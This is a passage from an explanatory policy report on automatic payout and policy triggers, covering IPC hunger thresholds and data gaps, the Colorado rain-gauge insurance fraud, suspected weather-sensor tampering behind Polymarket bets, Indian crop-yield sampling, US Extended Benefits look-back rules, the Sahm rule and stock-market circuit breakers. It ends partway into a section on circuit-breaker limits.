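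The average is a debatable standard, because the IPC trains committees not to average their indicators. Suppose three indicators put 10, 20 and 45 percent of a district in crisis. The average is 25 percent, but a committee might reasonably settle on 15 if the highest figure came from a question that misleads in that district. A question about eating wild plants, for example, can mislead where people eat them routinely and not only in desperation. Lentz and colleagues dropped each indicator in turn and the gap remained, so no single bad question produced it. The surveys could still overstate hunger as a group. Committees may also lower their figures because they expect aid to arrive. The researchers could test this only in Afghanistan, where the result was inconclusive.

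The 66.2 million figure therefore measures how far committees' estimates fall below their own survey data. It is good evidence that the committees are cautious, but weaker evidence of how many hungry people they miss.

The study also can't show how a committee behaves when its classification automatically releases money. In most of these assessments, crossing the 20 percent threshold only gave donors information. In Somalia, an analyst who knows that $20m depends on the result has a reason to round up, as well as the usual reasons to round down.

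### The charge that the numbers are inflated

Many people who use the IPC believe that it exaggerates. Lentz and colleagues interviewed 21 analysts, donors and others who knew the system, and a common complaint was that committees meet behind closed doors and produce inflated figures. One donor pointed out that members have a reason to raise the numbers, because a larger crisis attracts more money. A former member said the process probably overestimated the number of people in need, though people generally agreed on the phase.

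The official figures were more often too low than too high in 14 of the 15 countries, so the survey data don't support the suspicion that these committees generally overstate hunger. The suspicion is reasonable, since some of the agencies on the committees also run the aid programmes. Some assessments did go above the average of their indicators, and a global pattern can't rule out favouritism towards a particular region.

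Governments may also want hunger to be classified as less severe. Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid policy, warns in NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) that the system loses credibility if governments can influence the results, including by deciding where surveyors may go. Officials often resist the word "famine" because they fear it will drive away investment.

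The dispute became public over Gaza in 2025, when The Jewish Chronicle reported that the IPC had lowered its threshold for famine. The argument was over measuring malnutrition by children's arm circumference, which has a 15 percent cut-off, instead of by weight for height, which has a 30 percent cut-off. The IPC's manual, last updated in 2021, already listed both measures, so the 15 percent cut-off was not invented for Gaza. But according to the manual, the IPC had to set its rules for arm measurements without agreement among experts, so it was fair to ask how well the two measures match.

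The IPC has been willing to have its figures examined. It approached Lentz and her colleagues in 2021 to evaluate its system.

### When the monitor goes offline

Even an unbiased committee needs recent data, and FEWS NET has been one of the main suppliers. On 27 January 2025, the contractor that ran it received a stop-work order during the US government's freeze on foreign aid, and the website went offline two days later, according to Context, a news site. It returned in June. FEWS NET (2025) said that restoring full coverage would take some months and that its staff would try to fill the gaps in the data.

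In August 2026 aid workers noticed that reports on Somalia had stopped, and FEWS NET left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of a regular outlook on food needs. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former US aid official who now runs Refugees International, told NPR that the US government did not want its own monitor to document the damage from its aid cuts. The State Department said coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and promised to resume reporting on all three countries in September. By late November, two UN agencies listed Somalia and Yemen among the five places facing the most serious hunger threats (Schoenthaler, 2026, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*).

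The Somalia trigger of 2020 uses projections that FEWS NET produces with a Somali monitoring unit. Without FEWS NET, the unit can continue making projections, but with less information.

The World Bank reports that the World Food Programme interviewed 800,000 households in 2025, down from 1.1 million a year earlier. In March 2026, only two of 18 countries in West and Central Africa could collect new survey data for their regional equivalent of the IPC. *When crises disappear from view* (2026), from the food policy research institute IFPRI, reports that satellites and AI can fill some of the gaps but can't replace regular interviews on the ground.

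The World Bank article also makes the doubtful claim that "nearly one in three people living in crisis-affected areas" were outside official monitoring. Its own figures are 44 million people out of 335 million, or 13 percent. Of the 65 countries and territories it discusses, 18, or 28 percent, lacked usable data, so "one in three" probably describes countries rather than people. The bank repeats the figure as a share of people in a list of key facts, *Global hunger nears one billion as food security monitoring goes dark*.

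### How no data becomes no crisis

Suppose a country has ten regions of one million people each, and a fund pays out if more than 20 percent of the population is in Phase 3 or worse. In eight regions the share is 15 percent. In the other two, which fighting has cut off, it is 60 percent.

| Treatment of the two cut-off regions | National share | Does the fund pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyors reach them | 24% | Yes |
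| Analysts leave them out | 15% | No |
| Analysts count them as zero | 12% | No |

The national figure is likely to understate hunger when fighting keeps surveyors out of some areas. Fighting also causes hunger, so the figure leaves out the people who most need the money.

The global count of acutely hungry people fell from 282 million in 2023 to 266 million in 2025, but the global report that published the figure attributed part of the fall to covering fewer countries, according to the World Hunger Education Service's *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026).

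A rule that pays when a number exceeds 20 percent will, by default, pay nothing if the data disappear entirely. Weak data can have the same effect. Under the IPC's rules, a committee with only the lowest acceptable level of evidence can assign an area to a phase but can't publish how many people are in each phase. It could declare a district in crisis without producing the percentage that a trigger like Somalia's requires. A gap in the data can also disable a condition that depends on hunger rising, because analysts need an earlier figure for comparison. Lentz told Context that such data are hard to rebuild afterwards.

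There are fixes for some of these problems. In *New guidelines to enhance food insecurity and malnutrition analysis* (2019), the IPC announced methods for areas aid workers can't enter and a new category, "Famine Likely". The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Food insecurity* describes an automated alert that uses the same 20 percent threshold. Its designers calculate how much of the population each analysis covers and try to identify partial analyses, so that a change in coverage isn't mistaken for a change in hunger.

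A fund could also give its trigger a third result, "can't tell", for when the data are too old or cover too few people. A named official would then have to consult a backup source and decide within a few days whether to pay. The cost-loss rule can guide that decision. If acting early costs a quarter of the loss it would prevent, and regions that lose their surveys turn out to be in crisis 40 percent of the time, the official should act without waiting for the missing data. Paying automatically whenever data disappear would be riskier, because a government that wanted the money could get it by keeping surveyors out.

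## Tampering with the instruments that decide payouts

A government can distort a hunger trigger by keeping surveyors out. Farmers in Colorado distorted a rainfall trigger by keeping rain out of the gauges, and collected about $3m in 2017. The fraud is unusually well documented because they pleaded guilty. In Malawi, by contrast, an honest error in the crop model caused most of the trigger's failure.

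### Insurance that pays on rain

The farmers' policies used the rainfall index of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which insures land used for grazing and animal feed. The index divides the country into cells a quarter of a degree on each side, or about 17 miles by 14 in southern Colorado. A farmer chooses at least two two-month periods in which rain matters most and a coverage level, which ProAg (2025), an insurer, gives as 70 to 90 percent of normal. The policy pays when the cell's rainfall is below that level, and the payment grows with the shortfall:

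payment = cover × (coverage level − index) ÷ coverage level

The index here is the period's rain as a percentage of the long-term average for that period. Suppose a rancher has $40,000 of cover for April and May at the 90 percent level. If the cell gets 67.5 percent of its average rain, the rancher receives a quarter of the cover, or $10,000.

The insurer pays without checking whether the grass grew. The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Pasture, Rangeland, Forage* explains that farmers don't need to file a claim and that a ranch with plenty of rain can still receive a payment if its grid cell was dry. The policies are also cheap. The Colorado Sun puts the premium at about $200 for each $2,000 of possible payout, with the government covering roughly half. The farmer's share isn't due until the end of the season, so it can come out of the payout.

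### Found in January, paid in June

Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers raised cattle near Springfield, in dry south-eastern Colorado. Between July 2016 and June 2017, they and their helpers obstructed or damaged rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas. AgWeb's *Rain Robbers* reports at least 16 affected weather stations and $3,131,067 in false claims. AgWeb says the claims were made under a plan for crops planted each year as animal feed, while The Colorado Sun describes the plan for permanent pasture, which uses the same index.

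| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2017 | A maintenance crew finds cut wires at a gauge in Kansas |
| Early 2017 | USDA investigators contact the National Weather Service about suspicious insurance data |
| January to April 2017 | Technicians file more than a dozen repair reports |
| 23 to 28 June 2017 | Esch and Jagers receive about $3.1m |
| December 2020 | A farmhand files a whistleblower lawsuit |
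| May 2023 | A grand jury indicts both farmers |
| February 2024 | Prosecutors announce the settlement and prison terms |

Months before most of the money went out, technicians had found the damage and USDA had noticed the odd insurance data. Weather service staff had also seen storms on radar pass over gauges that recorded no rain. Jennifer Stark, who ran the service's office in Pueblo, told The Colorado Sun that her staff had not considered that people were responsible.

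The weather service knew which gauges had failed, but it had no reason to look at insurance policies. The insurance agency could see unusual payouts, but not the readings behind them. *Rainfall Index (RI) Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage (PRF) Technology*, a USDA Risk Management Agency training document from August 2017, says that the agency does not learn which stations contributed to the index, does not modify the results, and that the data are "conclusively presumed to be accurate". Such a rule prevents long disputes with farmers whose own gauges give different readings, but it leaves little room to stop a payment when the official gauge is at fault.

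The whistleblower, a farmhand, came forward about three and a half years after the payments. According to a prosecutor quoted by AgWeb, he had tampered with many of the gauges himself and had extorted money from Esch to stay quiet. He died in 2023, and his estate received about $500,000 under a US law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. His inside knowledge helped, but USDA had become suspicious from its analysis of the data long before he came forward.

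### What the farmers admitted

Esch and Jagers pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the conspiracy. A court ordered them to pay a combined $3.1m in restitution and sentenced Esch to two months in prison and Jagers to six. They also paid $3.5m to settle civil claims. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, notes in its announcement, *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, that the civil claims remain allegations and that the two men admitted liability only in their guilty pleas.

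The farmhand claimed that the tampering had gone on since at least 2010 or 2011, but nobody has proved this. Prosecutors looked into earlier and later years but ran into legal time limits.

The total cost to the two men was $6.6m, a little over twice what they had taken, but that is a weaker deterrent than it seems. If a cheat gains $3.1m when the fraud succeeds and loses a net $3.5m when it fails, the fraud is profitable on average as long as the chance of getting caught is below 47 percent. Prison, legal costs and disgrace make it less attractive, but the farmers didn't face most of those until seven years later.

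The fraud also sent money to people who had done nothing wrong, because the index sets the payment for every policyholder in a cell. AgWeb reports that Colorado producers claimed $8.52m in 2017 based on suspicious gauge readings, and that about $3.54m of this went to a small group around Springfield. Some of the rest may have been due anyway, since false readings can exaggerate a real dry spell.

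Routine audits would probably miss another case of tampering. USDA told The Colorado Sun that its review of a sample of 2022 policies had found no errors related to fraud. But a reviewer who compares a policy with the official index will find the payment correct even if somebody covered the gauge.

### A thermometer at a Paris airport

In April 2026, two strange readings from a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport settled bets on Polymarket, a prediction market that takes bets on events such as a city's highest temperature that day. On the evening of 6 April, the reading jumped by about 4°C. On 15 April, it reached 18.8°C in the afternoon, fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity plunged, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). People bet about $1.4m on the two days' temperatures, with each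 day's total more than double the usual amount.

One trader staked $119 on the second day and made a profit of $21,398 (NPR, *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*, 2026). The price implied a chance of about 1 in 180. The stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet, and the trader later deleted the account. No other station in the area recorded the spike. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports a $14,000 win on 6 April, while Euronews (2026) puts that day's profit at almost €30,000.

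None of this proves that a bettor touched the sensor. The best evidence of tampering comes from Météo-France, the national weather service, which filed a complaint with the airport police and told DL News that it had relied on "physical findings" on one of its instruments as well as the sensor data. The idea that someone used a hairdryer or a lighter began as speculation on internet forums. In late April the police were still investigating and the cause was unconfirmed. News reports linked the trader to the spike only through the bet.

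Volunteers at Infoclimat, a French weather association, reported both spikes to Météo-France. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies parametric insurance for clients at the airport, also gave a warning. Polymarket nevertheless kept using the same thermometer for 13 days after the first spike. On 19 April it switched to data from another airport, Paris-Le Bourget. This removed the suspect instrument, but if a single sensor still decides the bet, someone could tamper with that one too.

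In July the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*, 2026). One of its concerns was that people could manipulate some of the bets, according to Pravda's *Francúzsko nariadilo zablokovať prístup k platforme Polymarket* (2026). In August Polymarket said it was challenging the block in court (24matins, *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer*, 2026). The order doesn't establish what happened at the airport.

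### What makes an index easy to corrupt

The bet was on the day's highest temperature, so a single false reading could change it. The Colorado policies used total rainfall over two months, so the farmers had to tamper with many gauges over a whole season. An index based on a total or an average is much harder to manipulate than one based on an extreme.

The incentive to tamper also depends on how the payout is calculated. In Paris, one degree could decide whether a bet paid everything or nothing. The rainfall policies pay in proportion to the shortfall, so understating the rain slightly earns only a little. Each further inch of unrecorded rain still brings more money, but a large gain requires a large fraud, which leaves more evidence.

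Both rules were public, as they should be, because people need to know what they are buying. Publishing the readings also helped outsiders spot the anomalies in Paris. Keeping the instruments secret is a weak alternative. The US weather agency did not release the list of stations behind each day's index, yet the farmers found at least 16 gauges across two states, and Stark still isn't sure how they did it.

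An insurer also can't control who else uses its index. Pilots, air traffic controllers, parametric insurers and bettors all used the airport thermometer. Hallali pointed out that false readings there could endanger aircraft. Even if nobody would bother to cheat an insurance contract, somebody who heats a sensor to win a bet may also trigger or prevent its payout.

### When officials take the measurement

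India's main crop insurance scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana, depends on measurements that people make by hand. State officials harvest small sample plots, weigh the crop and calculate an average yield for the area. If the average falls below a threshold based on past harvests, every insured farmer growing that crop in the area receives the same percentage of their cover. For a major crop, the sample can be as small as four plots in a village.

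With so few plots, one false figure can change the payout for a whole village. Suppose the threshold is 1,000kg a hectare and all four plots yield 800kg. The shortfall is 20 percent, so the insurer pays 20 percent of the cover. If somebody records one plot's yield as 400kg, the average drops to 700kg and every farmer in the village gets 30 percent.

Farmers and local politicians have reason to want a low yield figure, while insurers have reason to want a high one. Insurers can send observers to the harvest and contest the results. India's agriculture ministry has told parliament that yield disputes between insurers and states are one cause of late payments. The existence of these disputes doesn't show which side is usually right.

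A figure can also be low without any tampering. If yields in the village typically vary by 300kg from plot to plot, the average of four randomly chosen plots will typically be off by about 150kg, which is more than the effect of the false entry in the example. Investigators in Colorado could inspect a damaged gauge, but nobody can harvest the same plot twice, so an insurer that wants to check a measurement needs to be there when the plot is harvested.

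Crop-cutting teams and the hunger committees that seem to mark areas down near the 20 percent line work with similarly uncertain evidence, but a crop-cutting team's figure obliges somebody to pay. To make the figures easier to check, India has introduced a phone app for recording sample harvests. Since the 2023 monsoon season, India has also given estimates from satellites and crop models a 30 percent weight in yield figures for rice and wheat.

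In the example, if the satellite estimate were correct at 800kg, the combined yield would be 70 percent of 700kg plus 30 percent of 800kg, or 730kg, and the payout would be 27 percent. The false entry would still add seven percentage points to the payout, compared with ten without the blend. The blend therefore removes only 30 percent of the gain from cheating, and it introduces error from the satellite model.

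### Defences and the time they take

The US rainfall index already had several defences in 2017. It uses at least four stations for each cell, and the training document lists automatic checks on their readings. One check discards a gauge if its reading differs too much from those of more than half the other gauges in a one-degree box. This adds almost no delay, but it works only if most of the gauges have not been tampered with.

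Suppose five equally weighted gauges serve a cell that gets exactly its normal rain, and a farmer has $100,000 of cover at the 90 percent level. Blocked gauges record no rain, and the example ignores gauges farther away that the real system might also use.

| Gauges blocked | Payout without the check | Payout with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $11,111 | $0 |
| 2 | $33,333 | $0 |
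| 3 | $55,556 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $77,778 | $100,000 |

The check removes the false readings when one or two gauges are blocked. If three are blocked, each unblocked gauge's reading differs from those of most of its neighbours, so the check discards the accurate readings and the fraud pays more than it would with no check. This may not be what happened in 2017, but the farmers did tamper with many gauges in the same region.

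Another check discards readings far outside the local climate record. It does little to catch a blocked gauge, because a day without rain is normal in such a dry place. Comparing the gauges with radar is more promising, since radar can still detect rain when a gauge is covered. The index had a radar check for false zeros, but it mostly removed reports from one network of observers and evidently didn't prevent the payouts. Radar and satellites measure rainfall less directly than gauges do, so they are better for flagging suspect readings than for setting the payment.

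Acting on the repair reports would have been the easiest defence. If each report had automatically suspended the gauge's readings since the date it was last reliable, USDA could have recalculated the index without delaying payments, because the last of the reported April repairs came nearly eight weeks before the June payments.

Waiting longer helps only if somebody uses the time to investigate. The index is already slow. Flournoy (2026), in *2026 Crop Year Rainfall Index April*, issued the final figures for April and May on 3 August, about nine weeks after the period ended. A rancher buying feed may manage that wait, but a family that needs cash during a flood can't. The payout on a bet about yesterday's temperature could be delayed a week with almost no harm to anyone, and a comparison with two nearby stations would have exposed the Paris spikes within a day.

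Another option is to pay quickly and recover the money later, when the recipient is easy to find. Esch and Jagers had land, bank accounts and insurance records, so the government could recover its money even after seven years. An anonymous trader can withdraw the winnings and delete the account. Prediction markets therefore have more reason than crop insurers to check before paying, or to limit how much anyone can win from a single sensor.

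*Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, now uses data from The Weather Company to verify some of its weather bets. An outside verifier helps if it compares several sources, but not if it relays one station's reading.

The USDA Risk Management Agency (2026) also announced a switch in its data source, to another branch of the same weather agency. It says farmers will be able to look up the new data themselves, more stations can be added, and payments will be faster. The pasture plan switched in August 2026, and the plan for annual forage crops follows in April 2027. More stations and open data should make tampering harder to hide, but faster payments leave less time to find it, so USDA will need the repair reports and radar comparisons before it issues the final index.

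## Unemployment benefits that switch on with the jobless rate

The US Extended Benefits programme, like Malawi's drought insurance, has gone wrong without any tampering, because some of its rules are badly designed or out of date. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. The programme, which Congress created in 1970, adds 13 or 20 more when a state's unemployment is high. People take longer to find work in a recession, and the extra weeks are supposed to start without a vote.

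### When the extra weeks start

The triggers use two unemployment rates. The total unemployment rate comes from a monthly household survey and counts everyone who is out of work and looking for a job. The insured unemployment rate counts only people claiming regular benefits, as a share of workers in insured jobs.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 04-10, Change 7* (2010) gives the main triggers in permanent law. *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, by Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, lists one more, an insured unemployment rate of 6 percent.

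| Index | Threshold | Required rise | Extra weeks | Which states use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, 13-week average | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the last two years | 13 | All |
| Insured rate, 13-week average | 6% | None | 13 | Those that choose to |
| Total rate, three-month average | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the last two years | 13 | Those that choose to |
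| Total rate, three-month average | 8% | The same | 20 | Those that choose to |

The required rise is known as the look-back. The Labor Department says it restricts the extra weeks to periods of "high and rising unemployment". It also keeps a state where unemployment is always high from paying them permanently. There may be a practical reason too. Bell, Hedin and colleagues, in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, cite research suggesting that lawmakers compared each state's weekly claims with the same weeks of earlier years because seasonal adjustment was difficult and expensive.

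### High unemployment that has stopped rising

Suppose a state's total unemployment rate goes from 5 percent to 8 percent and stays there.

| Year | Total rate | Share of the rate one year earlier | Share of the rate two years earlier | Extra weeks with a two-year look-back? | Extra weeks with a three-year look-back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 100% | No | No |
| 2 | 8% | 160% | 160% | Yes | Yes |
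| 3 | 8% | 100% | 160% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 8% | 100% | 100% | No | Yes |
| 5 | 8% | 100% | 100% | No | No |

If a state's unemployment rate stays at 8 percent, the extra weeks of benefits stop in the third year, even though jobs are no easier to find. Unemployment would have to rise to 8.8 percent for the state to keep them.

In December 2010 the Labor Department expected many states to lose the extra weeks of benefits by early spring for this reason. Congress had just allowed states to look back three years instead of two, but each state had to change its own law to do so. By August 2011, 33 states had adopted the three-year lookback for the total unemployment rate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2011).

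Arizona had not adopted the longer look-back, which compares a state's unemployment rate with its rate three years earlier, and its extra weeks of benefits ended in June 2011. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2011-38* (2011) shows that Arizona's unemployment rate that October was 9.3 percent, slightly lower than in the previous two years but 155 percent of the rate three years earlier. Alabama had a rate of 9.9 percent and kept its extra weeks only because it had adopted the longer look-back.

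The longer look-back delayed the problem by a year. Between January and mid-May 2012, the extra weeks of benefits ended in 25 high-unemployment states, and more than 400,000 people lost them, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group. California's unemployment rate was 10.9 percent when it lost the extra weeks. Idaho was the last state to lose them, in July, with a rate of 7.7 percent.

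Congress renewed the three-year option but did not lengthen it, and it expired at the end of 2013. Congress also kept extending a separate emergency programme, though with fewer weeks of benefits. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose abolishing the look-back. In their simulation of a severe recession, this raises spending on the extra weeks from $15.7bn to $23.4bn a year. In a mild recession it adds no cost, because unemployment doesn't stay high for long enough.

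### Who is missing from the insured rate

The insured rate has a different flaw, because it stops counting people when they use up their regular benefits and move to extended ones. Suppose a state has 100,000 insured workers and 6,000 of them are claiming regular benefits, a rate of 6 percent. If 2,000 of those people are still jobless when their regular benefits run out, and no new claims come in, the official rate falls to 4 percent. That drop can end extended benefits just as those 2,000 people start to need them.

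Bell and colleagues found that this flaw ended the extra weeks too early in 33 states and territories from autumn 2020. The look-back mattered less this time because unemployment had been low before the pandemic. Minnesota's extra weeks ended in December 2020, when 25,302 people in the state were collecting them in the final week. The state's insured rate, which leaves out people on extensions, was 4.80 percent. With those people included, it would have been 7.41 percent and rising.

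More than 300,000 people in the affected states had been using the programme, but many could keep receiving benefits by moving to an emergency extension that Congress had created in March 2020 and lengthened twice. Congress did not change how the insured rate is calculated. Raderman (2022) noted in *Federal UI Hid the Shortcomings of State Extended Benefits* that the Build Back Better Act, the large social spending bill of the time, did not include unemployment insurance reform.

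### A 5 percent threshold that became harder to reach

The insured rate also depends on the share of unemployed people who claim benefits. That share has fallen far since the 1950s, apparently in part because states tightened their rules when their insurance funds ran short. Total unemployment must therefore now be much higher to reach the 5 percent threshold, which is an example of threshold drift.

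In the table below, the share of unemployed people claiming regular benefits comes from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Regular Program Insured Unemployment as a Percent of Total Unemployment* for the years up to 1984, the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* for 2013, and Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese for 2018. The last column is 5 percent divided by that share.

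| Period | Share claiming regular benefits | Total unemployment needed for an insured rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | About 50% | 10% |
| 1960s and 1970s | About 40% | 12.5% |
| 1984 | 30% | 16.7% |
| 2013 | 26% | 19.2% |
| 2018 | 28% | 17.9% |

This calculation exaggerates the problem, because a larger share of the unemployed claim benefits in a recession, when more of them have just lost steady jobs. In the 2001 downturn, the insured rate peaked at 3.0 percent and the total rate at 6.3 percent. At that ratio, the insured rate would reach 5 percent when total unemployment was about 10.5 percent, which is still above the October 2009 peak of 10 percent. Almost every state that got the extra weeks between 2008 and 2013 qualified through the total rate.

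The drift also differs between states. In 2018, 63 percent of New Jersey's short-term unemployed received regular benefits, compared with 11 percent in North Carolina. A state that makes benefits harder to get also makes its trigger harder to reach, even if its legislators never consider it.

States could avoid most of this by adopting the total-rate trigger, but they normally have to pay half the cost of the extra weeks. Before the pandemic, no more than 11 states had the trigger at any time, except when the federal government was paying the full cost. It did so after 2009, and 38 states had the trigger by August 2011, 26 of them only temporarily. Cost seems to have deterred states more than any disagreement about which index was better.

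The drift reversed in 2020, when an unusually large share of the unemployed claimed benefits. The programme switched on in every state except South Dakota, in many cases through the insured rate. But 2020 was an exception. In June 2026, people on continuing claims were only 1.06 percent of the labour force, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Unemployment Claims and the CLF*. This measure isn't quite the insured rate, but it is close enough to show that the insured rate was far below the 5 percent threshold.

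### The Sahm rule

In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed in 2019 that the government should send money to almost everyone when the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. Because the rule uses the change in unemployment rather than a fixed level, it still works if the normal level shifts over the decades. US stock exchanges had to fix a similar problem with trading halts that they had defined in index points.

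The first payment would total 0.7 percent of national output. If unemployment rose by two points or more over the next year, a second payment of the same size would follow. Sahm chose the unemployment rate as the trigger because it is available within days of the end of each month and, unlike output, needs little revision.

The Congressional Research Service reports in *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) that the rule fired by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. It fired early twice, in 1959 and 1969, and it fired in 1976 when no recession was under way or soon followed. Nine recessions are a small sample, and the service notes that no theory requires a recession to follow a half-point rise in unemployment.

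In July 2024 the rule fired again, with a rise of 0.53 points, but no recession followed. The economy had grown at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the second quarter, and employers were still adding jobs. At the time, Sahm told Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, "I am not concerned that, at this moment, we are in a recession."

She said the rule responds the same way whether employers want fewer workers or more people are looking for work, Fortune (2024) reported. Immigration had increased the number of people looking. Suppose a town has a labour force of 1,000, of whom 40, or 4 percent, are unemployed. Ten newcomers arrive, and at first only four find jobs. Unemployment rises to 46 out of 1,010, or 4.55 percent, which is enough to trigger the rule even though more people are working than before.

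This is probably only part of the answer. According to the Congressional Research Service, people who had lost jobs accounted for almost two thirds of the past year's increase in unemployment, and people entering or re-entering the labour force accounted for about one third. Without that third, the rise would have been about 0.35 points and the rule would not have fired. Sahm had mentioned in her 2019 paper that people joining or leaving the labour force might blur the signal, but she judged the rule "remarkably reliable" at the start of recessions.

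The false alarm cost nothing because Congress never adopted the payments. If Congress had, the government would have sent out about $200bn, based on an economy of roughly $29 trillion. Reason, a libertarian magazine, expressed relief that it hadn't, because the government was already on course for a $2 trillion deficit.

### Can the rule be repaired?

Economists have suggested other versions, including one that combines unemployment with job vacancies and one that uses unemployment in each state. Employ America, a research group, argued in 2024 that all of them showed much the same thing as the original, that unemployment had risen in a way that usually meant recession. They might therefore not have prevented this false alarm. The group also warned that versions designed to avoid every false alarm may fire only once a recession is under way.

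The size of the payment may be easier to fix than the index. A month before the rule fired, its reading was 0.43, according to Fortune (2024). A rise of a tenth of a point would have taken the payment from nothing to $200bn. If the payment had instead risen in a straight line from zero at 0.5 points to the full amount at 1.0, a reading of 0.53 would have released about $12bn. But this sliding scale would have paid nothing in April 2008, at the start of a very severe recession, when the reading was exactly 0.50. Starting the scale at 0.3 would help, but it would also cause more small false alarms.

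Under another option in Sahm's paper, Congress would set the amounts and prepare the payment system in advance, and the trigger would only start a vote on whether to pay. Legislators could then have refused to pay in 2024. The option would keep some of the speed of automatic payments, because the preparation would already be done. In 2008, the tax agency estimated that it would need 60 days just to program its computers after Congress settled the details.

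### Is Congress too slow?

Sahm has written that she wanted automatic relief as a way of "taking the politics out of it". The recession that began in December 2007 doesn't support the usual assumption that automatic relief would also be faster.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2008 | Congress's tax rebates become law |
| April 2008 | The Sahm rule would have fired |
| May to July 2008 | Most households receive their rebates |
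| July 2008 | Emergency unemployment benefits from Congress begin |
| 28 March 2009 | The Labor Department announces Extended Benefits for California |

Congress passed the rebates two months before the rule would have triggered payments. Sahm estimates that automatic payments would still have arrived somewhat sooner, because the administrative work would already have been done. In March 2020 Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 a person sooner than any trigger based on the monthly unemployment figure could have, because the latest figure, for February, showed no sign of trouble.

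Congress is much less reliable at extending benefits when a recession is mild. Its emergency unemployment programmes of 1991 and 2002 began after the recessions had ended, whereas the Sahm rule would have fired in November 1990 and June 2001. The Extended Benefits programme did no better in those years, because few states reached its thresholds. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese conclude that the programme has played "almost no role" in providing timely help.

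Congress also struggles to keep help going. Its emergency benefits lapsed five times during and after the 2007–09 recession. When the pandemic programmes lapsed in December 2020, Congress renewed them within days. But about 185,000 Californians who had run out of benefits could not claim again until March (Bell and colleagues), a delay that a good trigger would have prevented.

Speed also matters less for extra weeks of benefits than for direct payments. Someone who loses a job on the first day of a recession usually has 26 weeks of regular benefits to use first, so an extension on that day helps few people. In *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber simulated the common proposals for automatic extensions. The proposals would have provided about as many extra weeks in total as Congress approved in the recessions of 2001 and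 2007–09, at almost no additional cost, but Congress directed a larger share of its weeks to the places where jobs were scarcest.

An unnecessary extension may not do much harm. Critics worry that longer benefits discourage people from looking for work, and one study of neighbouring counties found that extensions raised unemployment. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese cite later work that found much smaller effects. Some of the best evidence comes from states' first unemployment estimates, which are often wrong, so two states with the same true rate can end up with different lengths of benefit. Chodorow-Reich and Karabarbounis, in *The limited macroeconomic effects of unemployment benefit extensions*, used these errors to separate the effect of benefits from that of a weak economy. A later study with the same method found that an extra month of benefits changed the unemployment rate by no more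 than 0.04 percentage points in either direction.

The case for automatic triggers is therefore stronger for extended benefits than for universal payments. A needless extension goes only to people who are still out of work after six months, so it costs little when there are few of them, while a needless universal payment costs $200bn at once. Congress could reasonably let a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, with no look-back, start and stop the extra weeks, and still require a vote for universal payments.

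## Stock-market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically halts trading for a few minutes, or for the rest of the day, when prices move by a set amount. It stops transactions, whereas a hurricane bond or a benefits rule releases money. The halt is supposed to give people time to read the news, find cash to cover their losses and decide whether prices have fallen far enough to buy.

A circuit breaker's index is also unusual because share prices depend on the decisions of people who know the threshold, whereas a hurricane bond has no effect on the air pressure in a storm. Some traders may sell sooner because they expect a halt, and so help to cause it, even if nobody tampers with the index.

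### The present US rules

The rule for the whole US market is based on how far the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, has fallen from the previous day's close. Schaeffer's Research's *Black Monday Anniversary* (2017) gives the three thresholds. The second column below assumes the index closed at 6,000 the day before.

| Fall from the previous close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
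|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day. If the index falls 7 percent, recovers and falls 7 percent again, trading continues unless the index falls 13 percent.

A separate rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual stocks. It sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 percent either side for large companies and 10 percent for most others. If a large company's stock has averaged $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. When the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Because the band moves with the price, a stock can lose a third of its value over a day without a pause, as long as it falls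 gradually.

### Limits that shrank as prices rose

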